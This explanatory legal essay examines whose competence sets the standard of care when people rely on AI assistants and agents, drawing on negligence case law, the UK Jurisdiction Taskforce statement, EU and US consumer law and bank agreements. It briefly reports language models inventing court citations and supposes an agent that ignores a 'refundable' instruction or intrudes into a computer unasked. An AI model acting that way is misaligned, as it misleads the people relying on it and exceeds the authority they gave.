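# Whose competence sets the standard of care when people rely on AI assistants

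## What a standard of care measures, and whose abilities count

When one person's carelessness injures another, or a buyer complains that a seller misled them, a court compares the conduct with a standard of care, which is the level of attention and skill that the law expects in the circumstances. It rarely judges people by their own best effort. Judges usually express the standard through an imagined benchmark person, such as the reasonable person, the competent professional or the average consumer. They developed these figures on the assumption that the people in the dispute did the reading, choosing and checking themselves.

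An AI assistant is a system that answers questions, recommends things or acts for its user. People now let assistants read contracts and pick products for them. An assistant can get through forty pages of terms in seconds and still miss a line that its user would have noticed. A court then has to decide whether to compare the user's attention or the assistant's with the standard of care, and whether that standard should change. The person's standard could stay the same, rise, fall, or be replaced by one based on the assistant's abilities. All four options build on older cases, in which people did their own looking and judging.

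### Why courts do not accept a person's best effort

The usual starting point is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near the boundary of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. Over five weeks, people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he replied that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay, but the rick still heated up and ignited, and the fire spread through his barn and stables and destroyed the cottages.

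Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether his client had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because a man should not be held liable for the misfortune of lacking great intelligence. He added that ordinary prudence was too uncertain to serve as a rule, and that judges had recently given up a prudence test for people who accept bills of exchange. Chief Justice Tindal thought individual judgment was the uncertain standard. It varies as much as the length of people's feet, he reasoned, so a rule based on it would draw "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all". He added that juries had long been able to decide whether someone had taken the care of a prudent man. His fellow judges also relied on the older principle that people must use their property so as not to injure their neighbours, and Menlove's intelligence made no difference to the damage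 when Vaughan's cottages burned.

*Vaughan v Menlove* is a poor test of honest incompetence, since Menlove had plenty of warning and one of the judges suspected him of thinking about his insurance. *Nettleship v Weston*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1971, is a better one. Mrs Weston, a learner driver, mounted the kerb and hit a lamp post, and Mr Nettleship, who was teaching her, broke a kneecap. The court held her to the standard of a competent, qualified driver, although everyone in the car knew she was not one. It halved Mr Nettleship's damages because he was partly at fault.

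Australia tried the alternative for two decades. Under a 1986 decision, a learner owed the supervising passenger only the care of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned that rule in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). One reason Chief Justice Gleeson gave was that four judges in the courts below had applied the "inexperienced driver" measure to the same accident and reached four different results. Case law rarely tests Tindal's point so directly. Gleeson still treated the supervisor's knowledge as relevant to whether the supervisor had taken enough care for his own safety.

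One objection is that the rule is harsh. *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a University of Western Ontario course note on the case, acknowledges that a person can do everything in their power and still fall short. Gleeson replied that the learner chose to drive, and so took on both the power to injure people and the responsibility for it. This reply works well for cars and hayricks, but it is weaker when the person being judged is a shopper who endangers only herself, and consumer law uses a different kind of benchmark person.

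### The benchmark persons

Negligence law generally compares the defendant with a **reasonable person**, someone of ordinary prudence in the same circumstances. English judges traditionally call this person the man on the Clapham omnibus, a London bus. In the UK Supreme Court's *Healthcare at Home Ltd v The Common Services Agency (Scotland)* (2014), a dispute about a public tender, Lord Reed explained that this passenger is a legal fiction, so a party cannot call actual passengers to testify about how they would have behaved. The court can hear evidence about the circumstances, but it applies the standard itself.

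When a task needs special skill, the standard is that of the **competent professional**, an ordinarily capable surgeon, solicitor or accountant who is neither the best in the field nor a beginner. The reasoning about learners also applies here. *Video Three Exploration*, a University of Cambridge teaching note, points out that Lord Justice Megaw, one of the judges in Mrs Weston's case, compared her with the young surgeon and the newly qualified solicitor. A student health worker owes the patient the minimum competence that safe treatment requires, according to *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, a teaching page from PolyU in Hong Kong. The standard depends on the task, and someone who lacks the skill for it may be careless in taking it on at all.

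EU law uses the **average consumer** as its model of a buyer. The Court of Justice defined this buyer in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1998), its ruling in the German case *Gut Springenheide*. The company sold eggs in packs labelled "six-grain — 10 fresh eggs", with a leaflet that praised the effect of the feed. The six cereals made up 60% of the feed, and a lower court thought many buyers would assume the hens ate nothing else. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked whether judges had to find out what buyers actually expected, by survey if necessary, or could use a legal construct. The Court of Justice chose the construct, so national courts must ask what the label would lead an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" to expect. A court that has particular difficulty deciding may still order a poll as guidance, and its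 national law then determines what share of buyers must be misled for the label to count as misleading.

The average consumer serves a different purpose from the reasonable person. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant with the reasonable person. In the egg case, the court used an imagined shopper to judge the seller's label, and nobody had accused a real shopper of carelessness. The more attentive the court assumes that shopper to be, the more leeway traders have. A demanding standard for the average consumer therefore gives real consumers less protection, even though no court ever finds that any of them did anything wrong.

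The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), the main EU law on unfair commercial practices, uses the average consumer as its benchmark and adds a lower one for the **vulnerable consumer**. If a practice is likely to distort the choices only of an identifiable group that is especially susceptible to it because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, a court judges the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. Ondrejová's *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (2025) describes the provision as a corrective to the average-consumer benchmark. The provision depends on who the buyers are, and it is far from obvious whether a healthy adult could ever fall into such a group by handing their shopping to software.

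United States law uses the **reasonable consumer** as its standard. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, a practice is deceptive if it concerns a point that matters and is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. When a seller targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the agency considers a reasonable member of that group. American judges also use a reasonable reader in contract cases. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes a buyer who tried to hold Pepsi to a television advertisement that offered a fighter jet for loyalty points. The judge dismissed the claim because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Arbel objects that the judge had no means of knowing how the teenagers Pepsi was addressing would have understood it.

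### What people do, or what they ought to do

Arbel's complaint raises the question of whether each of these benchmark figures describes how people behave or prescribes how they should. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, illustrate the difference with a spill on a supermarket floor. One can find out how long shops usually take to mop it up, or decide how long they should take. Lay people seem to blend the two. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* recounts a 2018 survey in which the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked more than two hundred people about thirteen legally relevant quantities, such as the number of weeks by which a building project runs late. The amount they called reasonable fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

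Courts tend to base the standard of care on what people should do rather than what they usually do, though to varying degrees. In 1837 the reasonable person standard was close to community habit. By 1932 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that the care people commonly take is usually reasonable but never defines what is reasonable, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". The standard for professionals is more descriptive, because judges rely heavily on what responsible members of the profession actually do, though they can reject a practice that makes no sense. The FTC's reasonable consumer standard is also mixed, since the word "reasonably" sets a norm but evidence of how buyers actually understood a claim often decides the case.

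The average consumer test is the hardest to classify, because the recitals to the 2005 directive state that it "is not a statistical test" but also tell courts to determine the consumer's typical reaction, which sounds like a matter of fact. In its *Compass Banca* ruling, the Court of Justice has since allowed evidence of cognitive biases to count. Some want to go further. Conventus Law reports that the Dutch consumer regulator has proposed a definition under which consumers have limited time and mental bandwidth. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, calls for a definition that reflects everybody's potential vulnerability online. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that no fundamental revision is needed and proposes only codifying the recent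 case law.

If most travellers within a few years let software book their flights and never open the fare page, not reading it would be ordinary conduct under a descriptive benchmark. Under a prescriptive one, a court could still hold that everybody ought to read it, just as Hand held that a whole trade's neglect of a precaution did not excuse its absence. By the same reasoning, a court could find people careless for not using an assistant if it came to think that a prudent person would have used one.

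### Three situations for the user

The question of how careful people must be when they rely on an assistant covers three situations, and a stricter standard takes something different from the user in each.

In the first case, the user is the person harmed. A man asks an assistant how much of a medicine he can safely take, follows the answer and falls ill. He claims against the provider, the company that built the assistant or offers it to the public. The provider replies that he should have read the packet. This is an argument of contributory negligence, which is carelessness by the injured person that reduces their damages. Americans usually speak of comparative fault. The Singapore District Court's *Wee Soon Wah v Syn Chevor Chee Meng Troy Anthony* (2026) relies on the usual test, under which the injured person is at fault if they ought to have foreseen that they might hurt themselves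 by not acting as a reasonably prudent person would. The court assumes normal intelligence and skill here too, so claimants cannot excuse themselves by saying they did their best, just as Menlove could not.

Solicitors Journal's *Haines v Talbott* reports a 2026 English High Court judgment about a 20-year-old driver who had put far too much oil in her engine. Her car filled the road with smoke and broke down, and a van hit her as she got out. The judge refused to lower the standard for her youth and inexperience, citing Mrs Weston's case, and cut her damages by 30%. The judge also found her careless for not switching on her hazard lights, but did not count this towards the reduction, because the lights would have made no difference in smoke that thick. The same logic should apply to checking an assistant. If the man with the medicine could not have discovered the mistake by reading the packet,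 his failure to read it should not reduce his damages.

Occasionally a claimant recovers nothing because the court finds that they accepted the risk. In *Hinkson v Holder* (1990), decided by the Divisional Court of Barbados, a driving instructor let a pupil take the test in his new van although he believed the pupil was not ready. The pupil scraped it along two poles, and the instructor recovered nothing. Mr Nettleship avoided that outcome because he had checked the insurance before getting in, which showed that he had not given up his right to claim. Providers will make a similar argument against users who click past a warning that an assistant can make mistakes, but a user can know of a risk without agreeing to bear it.

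In the second situation, the user harms someone else. A homeowner asks an assistant whether an inside wall is safe to remove, takes it down, and cracks the ceiling of the flat above. A stricter standard makes her compensate the neighbour, while a more lenient one leaves the loss with the neighbour, who never chose the assistant and could not have checked its answer. The reasons Tindal and Gleeson gave apply fully here, and they make it hard to argue that relying on software should excuse the homeowner.

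The third situation concerns the appointed reviewer, whom an employer or a statute expects to check an assistant's output before it takes effect. For example, a bank employee may have to approve an assistant's loan decisions. She did not choose the tool and gains little from it. A stricter standard would require her to spend more time on every file and expose her to blame, perhaps discipline or the loss of a licence, for errors that began in somebody else's system. An applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down may welcome the extra check, provided that a reviewer in that position can find the errors.

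### An agent buys a ticket

These questions become harder when the assistant acts rather than only advises. When it only advises, a person must still act before its mistake causes a loss, as when the man swallows the pills or the homeowner picks up the hammer. An agent here means an assistant that carries out the steps itself, including buying and paying. Unless someone has built in a pause for approval, no person checks the purchase before the agent pays. Courts in consumer cases are used to imagining a person who reads the agreement. *Tourism Law in Europe* describes two judgments about travel intermediaries in which the court's view of the consumer as a reader of the agreement shaped what it could demand of her. When an agent makes the purchase, a person may never have read the agreement.

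Suppose Ana tells an AI agent to book a refundable flight for up to 400 euros. The agent finds a fare within her limit on an airline's website. The airline states on the page, in small but legible type, that the fare is non-refundable. The agent buys the ticket. Ana has not seen the page, and she will lose the fare if she has to cancel.

Her position depends partly on whom she blames. If she blames the airline, the issue is whether the page was misleading, and a court would ordinarily ask how an average consumer would have understood it. An average consumer who read the page herself may well have noticed the small type. But the court could instead consider the average person who delegates, who wouldn't open the fare page because the point of delegating is to avoid doing so. It could also consider the software that actually read the page and ask how a competent agent would have handled the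 text, which leads towards the idea of an average AI buyer. Small type may be no obstacle to software that processes words regardless of their size.

Ana's case against the provider rests on a clear instruction that the agent failed to follow. The provider can answer that the booking confirmation was in her inbox and that a careful user would have read it while there was still time to cancel, if there was any. This is again an argument about contributory negligence, and it depends on how much checking a reasonable person does after paying for a service that people buy to avoid checking.

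Small changes to the facts would put Ana in the other two situations. If she had been spending her sister's money, she would have harmed someone else. If her employer had told her to approve every ticket before the agent paid, and she had clicked "approve" on this one, she would have been the reviewer. The small type and the agent's mistake are the same in all three versions. It is still open whether the reading of that line that counts should be Ana's own, a hypothetical attentive buyer's, or the agent's.

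## The view that using an assistant leaves the person's standard unchanged

The simplest way to settle Ana's case is to treat the assistant as a tool. A court would ask what a careful person in the user's position would have done, counting the assistant as one of the circumstances. A surgeon with an assistant would still have to operate as competently as other surgeons, and a homeowner who removes a wall would still owe the upstairs neighbour the same care. An influential panel of English lawyers has adopted a position close to this one, and the chair of the main American consumer regulator has made a similar argument.

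### Why the user's role might fix the standard

The argument starts with the person to whom care is owed. A patient with a tumour faces the same danger whether the radiologist reads her scan by eye or with software. If the radiologist owed her less care because software had done the first reading, she would lose protection because of a choice of equipment she had no say in. The homeowner's neighbour is in the same position, and he doesn't benefit from the time the software saves.

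A further, practical argument for a single standard is that software changes every few months. A judge who set one standard for people with a chatbot and another for people with a specialist research product would have to revise both after each release. A standard that varied with each defendant's software would be no easier to predict than the one Chief Justice Tindal rejected, which would have varied with each defendant's intelligence.

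Selbst observed in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that most AI systems assisted human decisions rather than acting on their own, and that people used them as they would any other new technology. That still describes the man who asks about his medicine, since he decides whether to take the pills, but it describes Ana less well because her agent paid before she could decide anything.

Not all lawyers accept that the human standard still applies when AI does the work. In *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, Flenley (2026) takes up the legal scholar Philip Morgan's question of whether a court should compare an AI agent's legal work with that of a reasonably competent human solicitor or apply some other test. If the user's role sets the standard, the court should compare it with the human solicitor's work, because the client hired a human solicitor.

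### The UK taskforce's starting point

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. The statement does not bind any court, but according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the taskforce points out that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The new statement's main conclusion is that existing law can resolve most disputes about AI harm without new legislation.

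The reasoning begins with legal personality, the status that allows a person or a company to own things, sue and be sued. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable for anything. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that responsibility therefore has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an assistant either, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits, including by using the software carelessly.

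Hospitals are less able to avoid liability. An NHS trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible even when it brings in others to do the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that a trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it had bought, even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

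Similar reasoning applies to chatbots that speak to customers. A business is generally liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. England has no decided case on this, so the taskforce cites a Canadian one, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

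Parliament could change this starting point. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, includes a section on whether AI systems should have separate legal personality. Even if they had it, an injured neighbour could still sue the homeowner for her own carelessness.

### Careless use, and the comparison with a child

Contracts decide most disputes between businesses that supply and use AI. Where no contract covers the loss, the taskforce turns to negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard and caused foreseeable harm. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that a careless user will often be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a narrow application will often be liable too, but the company behind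 a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable when somebody uses the model in a way the company could not foresee.

The homeowner's case is easy under this approach. She owes her neighbour a duty of care, and a cracked ceiling is a foreseeable result of removing a wall. The assistant matters only to whether she fell below the standard. A court would ask whether a prudent person would have relied on the assistant's answer and removed the wall, or would have called a structural engineer first.

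The tool comparison fits agents less well, and the taskforce doesn't always rely on it. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and on causation it compares an autonomous system with a human child. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the analogy is that a child's deliberate act usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. The taskforce therefore thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Liability depends largely on how closely somebody supervised the system or should have supervised it.

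Comparing an assistant to a tool is compatible with comparing it to a child, since the law judges an adult's conduct in both cases, but the adult has to do different things. A carpenter doesn't have to supervise a hammer, while taking care with a child is mostly supervision, and a more impulsive child needs more of it. Similarly, a user with an agent may have to set limits and watch for trouble, while a user with a chatbot only has to think before acting on the answer.

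### Professionals who use AI badly, or not at all

English courts generally judge professionals by the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. A professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of the profession accepts as proper. The later case of *Bolitho* added that this body of opinion must withstand logical analysis, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* notes. In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, both rules still apply to work with AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes what they require as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so a court will need expert evidence to decide what they require in a given case.

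The taskforce says a professional would probably fall short of the standard by, for example, using a new system from an untested provider on client work without first looking into it, or putting a client's privileged documents into a system that isn't secure. A professional who doesn't oversee the outputs at all is likely to be negligent, and oversight may include checking for errors and biases. Professionals should also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works.

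Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce reasons that AI "in a professional's hands, is a tool", as Legal Futures quotes it, so whether to use it is the same question as for any other tool. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives three examples. A radiologist does not use a reasonably priced system that is extremely good at spotting tumours. An auditor does not use software on a business with so many similar transactions that no human could review them one by one. A solicitor fails to tell a client that AI might help to review a large volume of documents. The solicitor's duty is the lightest of the three, since it only requires raising the option.

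American law reached a similar result with older equipment. Learned Hand's remark that courts must in the end decide what care requires comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the weather reports that would have sent them into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court still held these owners liable.

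Under *Bolam*, an English court is slower to do the same. A radiologist who reads scans unaided is not negligent as long as a responsible body of radiologists still does so and can give sound reasons for it. A duty to use AI therefore tends to arise after most of the profession has adopted it, or once the reasons for refusing no longer make sense. A&O Shearman finds the idea of such a duty surprising, because it would expect professionals to use their own judgment in choosing between adequate tools. The firm suspects that liability will arise only where the choice could make a major difference, though it concedes that the stakes are lower in some of the taskforce's examples.

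An unchanged standard can leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Suppose a doctor in private practice uses a well-tested system sensibly, and it gives a wrong answer that no competent doctor would have caught. The doctor was not careless, so the claim against her fails. Clyde & Co points out that the patient must then claim against the companies that built or supplied the system. Strict product liability, which does not depend on fault, currently covers AI only when it is built into a physical product. A patient may therefore have a strict liability claim if a scanner with built-in AI misdiagnoses them, but not if a chatbot misleads them with the same error. The Law Commission is reviewing that rule.

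### When the user is the person harmed

The taskforce's draft left out contributory negligence, but the final version includes it, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes, and applies the ordinary rules. The reduction in damages depends on how serious the user's fault was and how far it contributed to the harm, and it can never be total. Pinsent Masons quotes the examples of a user who ignores the system's instructions and warnings, and one who fails "to intervene when errors first emerged".

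The taskforce thinks that courts are more likely to find commercial users at fault than private ones. The ordinary test explains this without a special rule for consumers, because it takes account of the claimant's position. A firm that uses an assistant for its accounts has normally had documentation, a chance to test the product and staff who could check the results. It probably also makes money from using the assistant. A private user asking about their medicine has a chat window and perhaps a line of small print. In their analysis of the final statement, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) expect these disputes to centre on the type of user and the amount of verification.

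Private users can still lose part of their damages. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's example of an AI system that suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A private driver who knows of the likely hazard crosses anyway, gets stuck and claims the cost of recovering the vehicle. The taskforce thinks reducing the driver's damages would be appropriate.

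The example of the driver is narrower than the principle it illustrates. The taskforce's general wording covers a user who relies on an output when "it is obvious that the consequences of an AI error will be serious". The man with the medicine falls within that wording, because anybody knows that a wrong dose can be dangerous. But the driver knew about the sands, while the man had no idea that the answer he received was wrong. A court that followed the wording could reduce his damages for trusting any answer about a dose, while a court that followed the example would reduce them only if he had noticed a reason for doubt. The example seems the better guide, at least for users whom a provider has invited to ask medical questions, since otherwise the provider could blame them for using the service as intended.

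### The American position on agents

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He was discussing liability for AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also objected to language that makes agents sound like people, because companies could use it to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story" and wanted the agency to enforce existing laws.

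The chair made these remarks at a conference, and they did not create a rule. Forkast reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found in July 2026 that no federal guidance dealt specifically with agents. But the remarks fit the Commission's general power over unfair and deceptive practices, under which a company can be liable for misleading customers unintentionally.

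It is harder to hold someone responsible for what a tool does when the law requires intent. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the federal hacking statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer, which makes it a poor fit for a company whose agent breaks into one without being told to. The English law of deceit is similarly hard to apply to a chatbot's false statements, because it requires a human who knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

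Ferguson was talking about companies and the agents they deploy. A retailer would be responsible if its agent misled buyers. It doesn't follow that a buyer must check her own agent's purchases with any particular care, and American consumer law has not yet settled whether she must.

### The same mistake by lawyers and by people without them

Court filings with invented citations are a good test of whether a person's role fixes the standard of care. Language models sometimes make up cases with plausible names and reference numbers. Lawyers and people who represent themselves both make the same error of citing these cases in court filings, and anyone with access to a law library can detect it.

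The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which the Divisional Court decided two cases together in June 2025. In one, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a document for a housing claim. She denied using AI to draft it, and the judges did not accept her explanation. They decided that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but chose not to start any, and referred her to her regulator. The other case was a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, in which 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it. The judges referred the solicitor to his regulator as well.

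The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or took it from somebody else. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The case clearly illustrates the unchanged standard, because the solicitor failed in a duty he would also have had if his client had copied the cases out of a bad textbook.

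American appeal courts took the same approach in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and noted that it had considered and rejected a special certification rule for AI. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris* had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, and the Sixth Circuit said that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites research that put the hallucination rate of such products at between 17% and 33%. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company that reviewed these orders, notes that the *Fletcher* and *Lnu* courts would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been frank once the problem came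 out.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions worldwide. It contained 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These counts don't give an error rate for either group, because nobody knows how many filings went unchallenged. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that, with a few exceptions, the database includes a decision only if a court at least implied that a party had relied on invented material.

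In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure places the same basic duty on lawyers and unrepresented parties. Whoever signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 noted that the standard was the same for both groups, but that judges could take account of the special circumstances of people without lawyers. English law is similar. In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), Lord Sumption said that the lack of a lawyer does not usually justify a lower standard of compliance with court rules.

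Lawyers have further professional duties and a licence to lose. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer. Where there was a money figure, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Somebody in that case had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that rested on them, which the judge called a coverup.

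Courts are often more lenient with people who have no lawyer, but not always. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman appealing against a tax penalty gave the tribunal nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false and did not know how to check them. She lost her appeal for other reasons. In February 2024, however, the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Kruse v. Karlen* ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs after he filed a brief in which 22 of the 24 cited cases were fictitious.

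The record supports this view reasonably well for lawyers. They were never free to cite a case without reading it, so courts could apply existing duties to those who relied on AI. Courts have treated lay people less consistently. The duty is nominally the same, but a judge who excuses lay people because they could not have known how to check is arguably lowering the standard, even if the judge describes this as discretion.

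### Whether "unchanged" hides a new duty

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". The words "no longer" are a problem for the view that nothing has changed, because if ignorance used to be an excuse and now isn't, lawyers have a duty that they did not have before.

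The taskforce's statement contains a similar point. According to Clyde & Co, a professional who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough will find it hard to show that they used it with reasonable care. The firm advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they chose the tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Doctors never had to write such a note about a colleague's opinion or a textbook, so the old standard arguably now comes with a good deal of new work.

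The usual reply is that competence has always included knowing one's tools. An accountant who relies on a spreadsheet is expected to know that a formula can skip a row, and a surgeon has to learn a new instrument before operating with it. The taskforce similarly says that "reasonable skill and care" has always changed as techniques changed. On this account, the standard is still what a competent member of the profession would do, though the conduct that meets it changes.

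This view is more convincing when the user can check the output by ordinary professional means. A lawyer can open the law report and see whether a cited case is there without knowing how a language model works, so knowledge of the tool adds little to her existing duty. A radiologist who sees nothing where the software has marked a tumour has no comparable source to check, so she has to know how often the software is wrong and on what kinds of scan. Selbst listed the difficulty of predicting AI errors among the ways these systems complicate negligence law. That difficulty distinguishes them from the spreadsheet, whose faults an accountant can trace cell by cell. The taskforce partly addresses the problem by suggesting that a developer may itself owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that radiologists would struggle to detect its system's errors.

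The reply is weakest for private users. Nobody trains or licenses people to ask a chatbot about medicine, so knowledge of the tool can't be part of their professional competence. A court can only ask what an ordinary prudent person knows, and that changes with news coverage. A shopper who had never heard that chatbots invent answers was unremarkable in 2023 but may look careless in 2028, even if no court has decided to raise the standard. "Unchanged" accurately describes the legal test, but it is a poor guide to how much a user will have to do.

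### Ana's non-refundable ticket

If Ana's agent is a tool, her complaint against the airline depends on how an average consumer who read the fare page herself would have understood it, and it probably fails because the line was small but legible. The taskforce's statement would not help decide whether the agent's purchase bound her to the airline, since it does not cover the formation of contracts by AI, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Her claim against the provider is stronger, because the agent disregarded a clear instruction. That claim starts with her contract with the provider, whose terms may limit what she can recover. If the provider is liable and contributory negligence is available, it helps Ana that she is a private user, that she knew of no hazard, unlike the driver on the sands, and that a 400-euro fare is a modest loss to risk. The provider's best argument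 is that she left unread a confirmation email that said "non-refundable", which looks like a failure to intervene when the error first emerged. Whatever her bank's terms on agents may add, that should count against her only if she could still have cancelled when the email arrived and an ordinary traveller would have read it in time. If both conditions are met, a small reduction in her damages would be defensible, but there should be no reduction if the airline allowed no cancellation at all.

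## The view that people who delegate should take more care

Ana could have told her agent to show her the fare before it paid. If using an assistant doesn't change her standard of care, that omission counts against her only if an ordinary traveller would have asked to see the fare. On a stricter view it counts more heavily against her, because she took on a duty to watch the software when she gave it the booking knowing it could make mistakes. Several large American banks wrote a version of this view into their customer agreements in late 2026. The companies that build assistants have had a milder version in their terms for years.

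### Why delegating might call for more care

The argument relies on four facts about the user. She chose to delegate, as the learner driver in *Imbree v McNeilly* chose to drive. She knows, or has been told, that assistants make mistakes. She gains from the time she saves and can reasonably spend some of it on precautions. Only she knows what she wanted, which matters a good deal to banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report on a conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

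People who hold this view conclude from these facts that the user should instruct the assistant precisely, limit what it can do and check its work. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports much the same advice from experts, who say consumers need safeguards, limits and oversight when agents move money.

The four facts do not all support the same duty. Ana's knowledge of her own wishes is a good reason for her to state them clearly, but once she has typed "refundable", the agent has that information too. Her knowledge that assistants make mistakes is a reason to set limits on the agent and check its work. Her choice to delegate and her gain from it have more to do with who should bear a loss that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

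The user chose to rely on the agent and benefits from it, unlike people who had no part in the decision, such as the homeowner's neighbour or a bank that never agreed to deal with the agent. The argument is therefore strongest when the user harms one of these people. It doesn't distinguish the user from the provider, which chose to sell the agent and earns money from it. It hardly applies to the bank employee who has to approve an assistant's loan decisions, since her employer chose the tool and gets most of the benefit.

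### What the banks ask of their customers

Citi (2026) added Section H, on outside AI agents, to its online user agreement in November. It cautions customers against letting such agents into their accounts. If a customer does, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her. If the login details she gave the agent leak, Citi also treats whatever other people or agents do with them as authorised. The bank accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent's actions "conflict with any prompts or other instructions". The customer is responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and anything beyond the authority she gave, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". She must also monitor the agent to make sure its activities are accurate, complete and within its authority.

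Other banks took similar steps within a few weeks. 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America announced comparable policies in October, that PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and that Citizens emailed its customers the same week to warn that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant does. Wells Fargo followed on 24 November, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) confirms. The bank counts AI agents among a customer's representatives and treats their transactions as authorised, even those the customer did not want or intend.

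According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), large American banks decided within one week in October to let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own.

Citi's terms go well beyond the argument that customers should take more care. A customer who writes perfect instructions, caps the agent's spending and reads her transactions every evening still bears the loss if the agent misreads her instructions. This is closer to strict liability, because her care protects her only if it prevents the mistake.

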